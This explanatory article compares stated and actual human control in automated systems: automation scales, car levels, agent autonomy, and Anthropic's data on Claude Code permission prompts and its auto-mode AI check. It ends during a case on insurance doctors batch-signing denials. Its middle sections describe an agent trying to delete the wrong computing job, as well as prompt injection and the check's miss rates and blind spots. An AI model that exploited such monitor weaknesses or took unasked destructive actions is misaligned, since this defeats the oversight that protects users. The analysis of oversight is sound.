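# Levels of automation and the gap between claimed and actual human control in deployed systems

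## Levels of automation and the conditions of human control

Levels of automation are scales that describe how people and machines divide a task, from a person doing everything to a machine acting without any human control. Engineers drew up the best-known early scale in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea vehicles, and similar scales now exist for cars, clinical robots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by browsing the web, running code or sending messages). Makers use levels to describe their products, and regulators write them into rules. However, a level describes a system's design, and people may behave quite differently once the system is running.

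Take an email. A company has software that drafts replies to customers, and it can set the software up in different ways:

- Approve-each-step: the draft waits until an employee agrees to send it. People often call this "human in the loop".
- Stop-at-any-time: the software sends replies by itself while an employee watches and can halt it. The usual name is "human on the loop".
- Report-afterwards: the software sends the reply, and the employee learns of it later from a message, a log or an audit.

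Suppose the reply promises a refund that the company does not owe. Under approve-each-step, the employee can refuse to send it. Under stop-at-any-time, the employee can block it if they are looking at the right moment. Under report-afterwards, the employee learns of the promise only after the company has made it. The Pentagon sorts weapons into three categories in roughly the same way.

Suppose the approving employee has 900 drafts to clear in an eight-hour day, which leaves 32 seconds for each, and starts pressing "send" without reading. The company can still truthfully say that a person approves every email. A system's stated level is the degree of human control described by its maker, its operator or a rule. Its actual level is the degree of control that people exercise, or could exercise, when the system runs. In this company the two levels now differ, although nobody has changed the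 software or lied about it.

### The ten-level scale

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and the arms and sensors on them. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed levels of automation to counter the view, common at the time, that a system is either automated or not. Their original table ran to three pages, but most readers know a ten-line version from 2000, which Shneiderman (2020) reprints in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. The table below keeps the ten-line version's wording for the three levels that matter most here and paraphrases the rest.

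| Level | What the computer does | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | |
| 9 | Informs the human only if it decides to | |
| 8 | Informs the human only on request | |
| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | Report-afterwards |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | Stop-at-any-time |
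| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | Approve-each-step |
| 4 | Suggests one option | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | |
| 1 | Gives no help | |

Level 6 matches only loosely, because its veto window comes before the action, like the few seconds in which some email programs let the sender take a message back. Someone watching a running system may notice a problem only after forty wrong emails have gone out, and then stop the rest. Level 7 requires that the information reach someone, so if the software writes a log that nobody opens unless there is a complaint, the arrangement is closer to level 8.

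According to Shneiderman, Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, though the 1978 report was not meant to provide any.

### Four functions, four levels

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the idea in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by splitting a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a system has four levels of automation instead of the single level it had on the older scale.

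*Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes REsCUE, a tool for executive coaches that combines the highest and lowest levels of automation. It is at level 10 for gathering and analysing information, because it picks out unusual cues in a coaching session with no human help, but at level 1 for choosing and acting, because the coach alone works out what a cue means and whether to ask about it. The designers left this to the coach because people interpret such cues well and software does so unreliably. In aviation, by contrast, action has become more automated. An older ground-proximity system warns the pilot, who must then act. Its automatic successor takes control if the pilot does not, which the same paper puts at level 7.

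In the email example, an employee who approves every reply controls the model's last two functions. But if the employee reads only the software's summary of the customer's complaint, the software controls the first two, and a mistake in the summary can make a wrong reply look right.

### Cars

Drivers encounter levels of automation through J3016, a document from the engineering standards body SAE International. SAE introduced the levels in 2014 and, in a press release on a later revision, described them as a reference for laws, regulations and standards. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

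| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who deals with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System, in set conditions | System | Driver, on request |
| 4 | High automation | System, in set conditions | System | System |
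| 5 | Full automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The most important boundary for human control is between Levels 2 and 3. The Robot Report notes that SAE classes Levels 0 to 2 as "driver support systems" and Levels 3 to 5 as "automated driving systems." A Level 2 car may steer itself for an hour, but its driver must supervise throughout. SAE calls Level 1 "driver assistance," but in everyday speech the term also covers Level 2. Systems that only warn the driver fall outside the scale.

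Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation…*, uses Waymo's robotaxis as the example of Level 4. A system's level can determine which rules apply to it. China, for example, has published its first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026). Carmakers also advertise "Level 2+", which is not an SAE level. Noronha (2026), in *Different levels of ADAS explained*, warns Indian car buyers that such terms make it easy to misjudge how much control a system takes from the driver.

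Manufacturers assign a car's SAE level according to the role they have designed for the driver. The level does not depend on what the driver actually does, so a Level 2 car remains Level 2 when its driver falls asleep.

### AI agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base their scale on the user's involvement. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without that involvement, and they treat it as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. To show this, they give the same agent, with the same tools, the same request at every level, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

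- Level 1, operator: the user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request.
- Level 2, collaborator: user and agent agree a plan and split the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent plans and works, and asks the user for preferences and direction. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
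- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires a sign-off.
- Level 5, observer: the agent works alone. The user can read its log and has an emergency off-switch, and no other control.

At Level 4, the agent takes most actions without anyone's agreement, so the term "approver" can mislead readers into thinking that the user approves each step. The user can list beforehand which kinds of action need approval. For actions not on the list, the agent has to recognise which ones are consequential, and Feng and colleagues count this among the open problems. They also ask how designers can keep a disengaged user from rubber-stamping the agent's requests for approval.

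Their main policy proposal is the autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. An outside body, such as a government institute, non-profit or company, would issue it. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent will behave at the claimed level and no higher. The outside body would then run private tests. A certificate would hold only for a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a developer who gave the agent access to a database, for example, would have to renew it.

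For the tests, Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent alone on a set of tasks and checking whether it reaches a required score. An agent that succeeds is at Level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent passes. This procedure would measure how much involvement an agent needs, but the actual level depends on how carefully ordinary users read approval requests when busy, which the procedure would not measure.

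*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adopts the five levels in a tool that organisations can use to rate the risk of their own agents. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. Whoever fills in the form selects the level, so an organisation that describes its agent as Level 4 avoids the automatic high rating for Level 5, unless the agent scores high on one of the tool's twelve other measures, such as whether its actions are reversible. One of these measures covers human supervision, but the organisation provides that answer too.

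### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale differ in kind, although these scales present each level as a small step up from the last. At level 5 the system produces nothing unless a person acts, and they call this person a gate. The person becomes what they call a switch at level 6, where the output takes effect by default and the person affects it only by intervening.

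A person is a gate if the process stops without them, and a switch if it continues. For example, an employee is a gate if the emails stop when they go on holiday, but a switch if the emails keep going out. Anyone whose sign-off is compulsory is a gate, even if the signing has become mechanical.

Baum and Laux then sort switches by when the person can act. Someone monitoring in real time can change the current decision, while someone reading last week's log can change only future ones. A manager can also act in advance, for example by forbidding the software to promise refunds above $50, and adjust the limit later. A delay does not by itself rule out real-time oversight. If the company holds all its emails overnight and an employee can pull any of them in the morning, Baum and Laux count that as real-time oversight with a lag, because the employee can act before the emails take effect.

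One person can hold several of these positions at once. In their example, no single level describes a driver's control over a car. The car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is a gate for lane changes. It picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is a switch for routing. It brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react, so the driver can at most adjust the settings beforehand.

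Baum and Laux argue that a gate is not necessarily safer than a switch, even though the ten-level scale gives the person more control at level 5 than at level 6. An employee who clicks "approve" on everything at a gate oversees nothing, while a well-prepared colleague watching a live queue may stop more bad emails. For the same reason, they think Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which demands effective oversight, may protect people better than a rule that merely requires a human somewhere in the decision. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it cannot establish how often people at gates come to approve actions without reviewing them, but it does establish that this cannot be determined from the level number alone.

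Shneiderman objects instead that a single row of levels treats automation and human control as opposites. Surgical robots and airbags are both highly automated, but the robot gives the surgeon finer control over an incision, while the airbag leaves the driver no time to exercise any control. He would plot automation and human control on separate axes. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 paper on clinical robots, goes further and calls for four separate descriptions, including one of who approves high-risk actions and who remains accountable. Most scales leave out accountability. EE World Online reports that David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, listed among the standard criticisms of levels of automation that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome.

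### What a person needs in order to control a system

Baum and Laux write that a person in the right position also needs capacities, information and authority. Time and attention belong on the list as well. For the employee with the email queue, the conditions look like this:

- Information: the employee can see the draft, the customer's original message and the refund policy.
- Time: there are enough minutes to read them before the email goes out.
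- Competence: the employee knows the policy well enough to spot a wrong promise, and knows how to stop the software.
- Authority: the employee may refuse a draft without a manager's permission, and does not lose pay for refusing too many.
- Attention: the employee is actually reading.

Losing one of these can make the others useless. Shneiderman gives the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down. The software's designers believed it could not fail. The user manual did not describe it, and pilots were not trained to override it. The pilots had the authority to fly the aircraft themselves but lacked the information and practice they needed. Users of AI agents can face a milder form of this problem. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take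 over from an agent.

A company can supply information, time and authority by changing a screen, a quota or a job description. Attention and competence are harder to maintain because automation tends to weaken them.

Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Even diligent people are susceptible, because if the last 199 drafts were fine, reading the next one closely feels like a waste of time and usually is. A machine can also influence a person who acts as a gate. Baum and Laux cite 2019 experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which algorithmic risk scores changed people's decisions and sometimes made them worse or less fair, even though a person formally made every decision.

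Attention also fades when there is little to do. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, states in a design standard that users cannot stay aware of a system's condition passively. It requires designers to give them meaningful tasks at every level of automation, and warns that less involvement may slow their responses in an emergency and, over the years, erode their skills. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) adds that turning an active controller into a passive monitor is especially troubling when society still holds that person responsible for the result.

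In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave that operator to do whatever they could not work out how to automate, including stepping in when the automation fails. People keep a skill by using it, but an operator who only watches gets no practice. That operator must then take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than the one they used to do every day. Bainbridge also cited vigilance research suggesting that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. A more reliable system can therefore need a better-trained operator, because its rarer failures give the operator less practice.

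Her argument applies most directly to people who act as switches, such as a pilot or driver who monitors. A person who acts as a gate has to do something each time, but approving a reply does not exercise the skill of writing a good one. An employee who has approved drafts for two years may no longer be quick to see what is wrong with one.

### Counting what gets through

Coverage is the share of a system's actions that a person sees before they take effect. The approval rate is the share of requests that the person accepts. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful actions that the reviewer stops. With these, anyone can estimate how much harm a given arrangement lets through:

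harmful actions that get through = N × p × (1 − c × d)

If a system attempts N actions and a share p of them are harmful, it attempts N × p harmful actions. Coverage, c, is the share of actions the reviewer sees, and the catch rate, d, is the share of harmful actions the reviewer recognises among those seen. The reviewer must both see and recognise a harmful action to stop it, so the reviewer stops a share c × d of the harmful actions and the rest get through.

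In a hypothetical example, the company's software writes 10,000 emails a month, and 50 of them (0.5 per cent) contain a harmful mistake. Employees see 40 per cent of the emails before they go out and catch 70 per cent of the harmful mistakes in those. They therefore see 20 of the 50 harmful emails and stop 14, and the remaining 36 reach customers.

The company now announces that a person will approve every email, but it hires nobody. Coverage rises to 100 per cent, and the same employees have two and a half times as much to read. If their catch rate falls to 24 per cent, they stop 12 bad emails and let 38 through. The stated level has gone up, but customers are slightly worse off. Full coverage helps only if the catch rate stays above 28 per cent.

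The formula assumes that harmful and harmless actions are equally likely to reach the reviewer. This is often false because the software selects what to show, and c must then be the coverage of harmful actions alone. A company that shows its staff only the strangest tenth of its emails may cover most of the mistakes if mistakes look strange, but almost none if they look routine. With report-afterwards, c is zero and all 50 bad emails go out, though later review can repair some of the damage or lower p for the following month.

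The approval rate is not in the formula, although it is often the easiest of these figures to obtain. By itself it is of little use when harm is rare. In the original set-up, employees who refuse only the 14 bad emails they spot approve 99.65 per cent of what they see, compared with 99.5 per cent for perfect reviewers and 100 per cent for people who never read anything.

The approval rate is more useful alongside an estimate of p, the share of reviewed actions that are harmful. Reviewers cannot catch more harmful actions than they refuse, so the catch rate d is at most (1 − approval rate) ÷ p. If 5 per cent of requests are harmful and reviewers approve 99 per cent, they catch at most one harmful request in five. Someone has to recheck a sample of the decisions independently to estimate p. An operator can measure d directly by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the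 reviewers stop, much as airport security projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

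## Approving each command: permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has published figures on both how often users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve the agent's requests and how often people stop a dangerous command planted among them. A developer describes a task to the agent, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads and edits the project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer. A command can do almost anything the developer could do by typing it, including deleting files, publishing private code or shutting down a company's servers.

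### What the prompt promises

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent shows the user a proposed action and waits for them to decide whether it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, this happens before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The same page calls Manual the mode "that reviews every action", which is slightly too strong, because the agent can read the project's files without asking.

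Claude Code usually started in Manual mode until August 2026, so its stated level of automation was that the user approved each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this "a safe default". In Baum and Laux's terms, the user was a gate, because the work stopped at the next prompt if they left their desk.

With a permission prompt, a person has to agree to a command before it runs, but they may not know enough to judge it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A user asked to approve that deletion would have to notice whether the job was theirs, which is difficult because a command to delete a colleague's job looks almost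 exactly like the right one.

### Approvals, refusals and standing permissions

Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), up from 93 per cent in the March article. Neither article explains how Anthropic counted or why the rate rose. Anthropic thinks many users click through by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

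It contrasts this with how people treat plans. In plan mode, the agent researches a task and writes out what it intends to do, and the user accepts the plan or sends it back. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, thirteen times the rate for single commands. This shows that people engage with plans, but it does not measure how well they spot danger, because a user may reject a plan if they prefer a different design.

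Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see by writing allow rules, which let Claude Code run matching commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the terminal version had written at least one for shell commands (instructions typed into a terminal), and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A rule can be as narrow as the command that runs a project's tests, but many are much broader. Anthropic counts 5 per cent who allow any shell command and another 43 per cent who allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic regards the two kinds of rule as essentially equivalent, because a Python program can itself delete files or start other programs.

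Users can also switch to bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts and checks. The launch option for it is called "dangerously skip permissions". A quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode, and 62 per cent of users had used it or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

The 97 per cent therefore describes only the prompts that people saw. Coverage is close to zero in a bypass session, and in other sessions an allow rule can let whole families of commands run without a prompt. We can't calculate total coverage from these figures, because sessions differ in length and the people who bypass checks may well run the longest ones. Even so, people approved almost nothing in a quarter of interactive sessions that summer, when Claude Code's stated level was approve-each-step.

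Those users chose to work without prompts, and Anthropic did not mislead them. An employer could more easily be mistaken about whether its developers use prompts. It might assure a customer that they approve every command when half of their computers run commands without approval, and it would have to check their settings to find out.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate can show

Suppose users see 1,000 requests and refuse 30. Whether that is good or bad depends on how many of the 1,000 were harmful.

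| Harmful requests per 1,000 | Approval rate of a perfect reviewer | Most harmful requests that 30 refusals could stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1 |
| 30 | 97% | 30 |
| 100 | 90% | 30 |

In the first two rows, users who approve 97 per cent of requests could be refusing every harmful command. In any row, they could also be refusing none, because all 30 refusals may have been of harmless commands that the user disliked. If more than 3 per cent of requests were harmful, some harmful commands must have got through. Otherwise, the approval rate doesn't show whether any did.

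The true share is probably far lower. Anthropic collected 52 real dangerous actions to test its software on, and explained that the set was small because Claude first has to attempt something dangerous in a real session. The rise from 93 per cent is also hard to interpret, since users may have become careless or the agent may have been proposing fewer bad commands.

### Experienced users

Users tend to run Claude Code with full auto-approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

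Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

However, users interrupt for many reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 14 per cent, the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic does not list preventing a dangerous action among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented one.

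Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favourably, reporting that these users "don't intervene much more often". They let about 91 per cent of turns run uninterrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so many turns may give no reason to interrupt.

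The study also covered agents that other companies had built on Claude. People were involved in 87 per cent of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Based on the study, Anthropic advised against rules that require a person to approve every action, because it expects such rules to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The February data cannot establish that they are, because it includes no count of the harmful actions that nobody interrupted.

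### The planted command

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly in an experiment published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

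Anthropic compared the testers with its automated check, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges harmful. On the same commands, the testers caught 143 (13.6 per cent) and the check caught 937 (89.0 per cent). The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
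| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could veto a command, they would stop 943 of the 1,053 (89.6 per cent). That is about half a percentage point more than the check would stop alone, and 76 points more than the person would stop alone.

The person adds even less than the separate catch rates suggest. If the testers' mistakes were independent of the check's, they should have caught 13.6 per cent of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 16, but they caught 6. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to catch too.

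Testers who had answered more prompts also did worse. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people, and Anthropic does not report whether it varied the timing at random. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Fatigue can explain only part of the failure, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

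### How far the results carry

The catch rate for working developers could be higher or lower than 13.6 per cent. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. A developer with access to a company's live database may read more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than usual. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while real mistakes can look as ordinary as the wrong job name in the earlier example.

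Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product, and published the result in the article announcing the change that the result supports. The article does not list the planted commands or report how many harmless commands the testers and the check refused during the study. False alarms matter because software that blocked every command would score 100 per cent.

The March article reported that, on 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real dangerous actions, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone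 had flagged it later, so people had caught at least some of them.

Some of these misses result from an effort to reduce interruptions. The check's fast first stage, on its own, missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first stage flags, which removes most of the false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through. After Anthropic later spent two weeks working on the check with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

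Anthropic's other main comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for sessions using the automated check was 2.4 per cent.

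Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how often each kind of session was flagged. If the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automated ones, about six manual sessions and seven automated ones would be seriously harmful, reversing the result. The two groups would be equal if automated sessions were 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. Users also chose their own mode, possibly according to how risky the work was.

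Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or file. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check switched on. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test provides little evidence of how well the check works.

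In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He also notes that the check missed 11 per cent of planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would limit the damage even when every reviewer fails.

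### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic calls the arrangement with the automated check "auto mode". It introduced the mode gradually:

- 24 March 2026: a trial version for customers on the Team plan.
- 10 July: general release to all Claude Code users.
- 14 August: the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that day.
- By 28 September: the default in version 2.1.283, which Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, described on that date. From this version on, it applies to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and through every cloud provider.
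- Late October: the announced date for making it the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Users can still choose Manual, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual unless someone changes the setting.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set. It lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project without further review, and sends most other actions to the check. The check compares each action with a list of things to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, and with what the user asked for. It does not read the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. When an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason and usually tries a safer approach. If the check blocks three actions in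 a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

On 23 September, Anthropic extended the check to shell commands that only read data or run in a sandbox (a closed-off environment), according to the product's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The change applies wherever the check runs on a server.

A user can also set limits in conversation. If they tell the agent "don't push" (don't upload code to the shared project), the check will block attempts to do so. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the instruction. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

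Auto mode suspends the broad allow rules, so if a user had let every Python command run unseen, a machine now reviews those commands. People who used bypass mode gain the same review. Anthropic admitted in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for users who actually read each command.

### Which level fits now

Auto mode is no longer approve-each-step, and Anthropic's documentation states this openly: the second model "reviews actions instead of you".

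The design lets a developer stop the agent at any time, but in practice this depends on someone watching the session. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually has three or four sessions running at once and just checks in on them. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) to review.

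During that night, the actual level for the agent's commands was report-afterwards. The code was still under approve-each-step, since Zhou could refuse any of the three pull requests before the changes were merged into the product. By default, the check also blocks an agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. People then review finished pieces of work instead of individual commands, which may suit them better, given how readily they reject plans. But a pull request shows only changes to code. If the agent had deleted something from cloud storage at 2 a.m., reviewing the code in the morning would not restore it and might not reveal the deletion.

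In auto mode, a second AI model reviews most actions that could do harm. The user can stop the agent while watching it, and otherwise learns of its actions later. Auto mode resembles Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, except that the second model, rather than the agent, is mostly responsible for recognising consequential actions.

The change would count as a loss of human control on the ten-level scale, yet it may let less harm through. If the experiment's catch rates held in real use and the reviewer saw every action, about 86 of every 100 harmful commands would get past a person, compared with 11 for the check.

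Some customers still go back to approving actions by hand for certain work. Zhou does so when Claude reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each action himself when a session can change live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. Anthropic also recommends personally reviewing Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. The advice is sound only if these reviewers do much better than the paid testers. That is plausible for experts reading a few important requests about a system they know, but the experiment did not test it.

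### Supporting the reviewer instead

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also regard approval fatigue as a real problem, but they want to help the reviewer do the job better. They point out that an agent's user has to get their own work done and also guard against the agent's mistakes, and that requests for approval interrupt the first job to demand the second. They also write that "Oversight degrades the overseer," applying Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to the users of agents.

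They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. This complicates the finding about rejected plans, because a user who has studied a plan may check the commands that follow less carefully. In Claude Code, the first option for accepting a plan normally also starts auto mode.

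Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems on user approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder. They present this as a risk and do not report observing it in a particular product.

Their proposals cover both the software and the workplace:

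- Friction: before an important decision, the interface asks the user to record their own view, or to answer a question such as what assumption their approval rests on.
- Batch review: the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together.
- Planted errors: the employer puts known mistakes into the agent's output, and a reviewer who misses them gets a break, a different task or more training.
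- Working conditions: reviewers take breaks, share long tasks in shifts, regularly do the work without AI, and have no productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

Anthropic's experiment was a large planted-error test. Anthropic used the result as a reason to take most decisions away from the reviewer, whereas Mitchell and colleagues would repeat such tests to find out when a reviewer needs help.

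The two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues also want automated checks for properties that need no human judgement, so that people can save their attention for decisions that do. Zhou's three pull requests in the morning are close to batch review. The main disagreement is about the person's role once software has handled the routine cases. Auto mode lets that person leave, then brings them back after repeated blocks, when something unusual may be happening in a session they have not looked at for hours. Bainbridge warned about this situation. Mitchell and colleagues would try to keep the person informed and practised throughout.

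They answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. They partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong and can increase unwarranted trust. A third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

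They also concede that early evidence suggests users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, and that measuring how attentively employees review is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could reuse for performance ratings. A vendor that competes on convenience has little reason to slow users down. Anthropic advertises that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, although those users chose the mode and may have been more productive anyway.

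The evidence so far favors Anthropic's case against ordinary prompts. Its check caught more than six times as many planted commands as people did, and the study's limits are unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the experiment compared the check only with ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show how people would do with the designs Mitchell and colleagues propose. They argue from research on other kinds of automation and report no trial of those designs with a coding agent.

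A trial would be worth running even if the check stays. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If better-supported reviewers caught half of those 116, the combined catch rate would rise from 89.6 to 94.5 per cent, and about half as many dangerous commands would get through.

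## Doctors signing batches of insurance denials

US health insurers commonly tell customers that a doctor makes any decision to refuse payment on medical grounds, and many states require it. Before an insurer can deny a claim because it considers the treatment not "medically necessary", a medical director (a physician employed by the insurer to review claims) has to look at the claim. No doctor is needed to reject a bill for other reasons, such as a lapsed policy. The stated level of automation for medical denials is therefore approve-each-step, with a doctor approving each denial.

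In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, were signing denials in bulk without opening patients' files. The reporters relied on internal company documents and interviews with former Cigna executives and doctors, some of them anonymous. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's coverage policy and use their own expertise.

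### How PxDx worked

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who joined the company in 2010, developed it with his team. A claim passes through it like this:

1. Cigna lists certain tests and procedures, and the diagnoses for which it considers each one necessary. For a vitamin D test, there are more than 200 accepted diagnosis codes.
2. After treating the patient, the doctor or laboratory sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
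3. Software compares the codes. If they match the list, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't match, the software sends the claim to a medical director, along with many others.
5. The medical director signs the batch electronically, and each patient receives a denial letter with that doctor's name on it.
6. The patient can appeal, or the treating doctor can resubmit the bill with a different code.

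"We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, estimating that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

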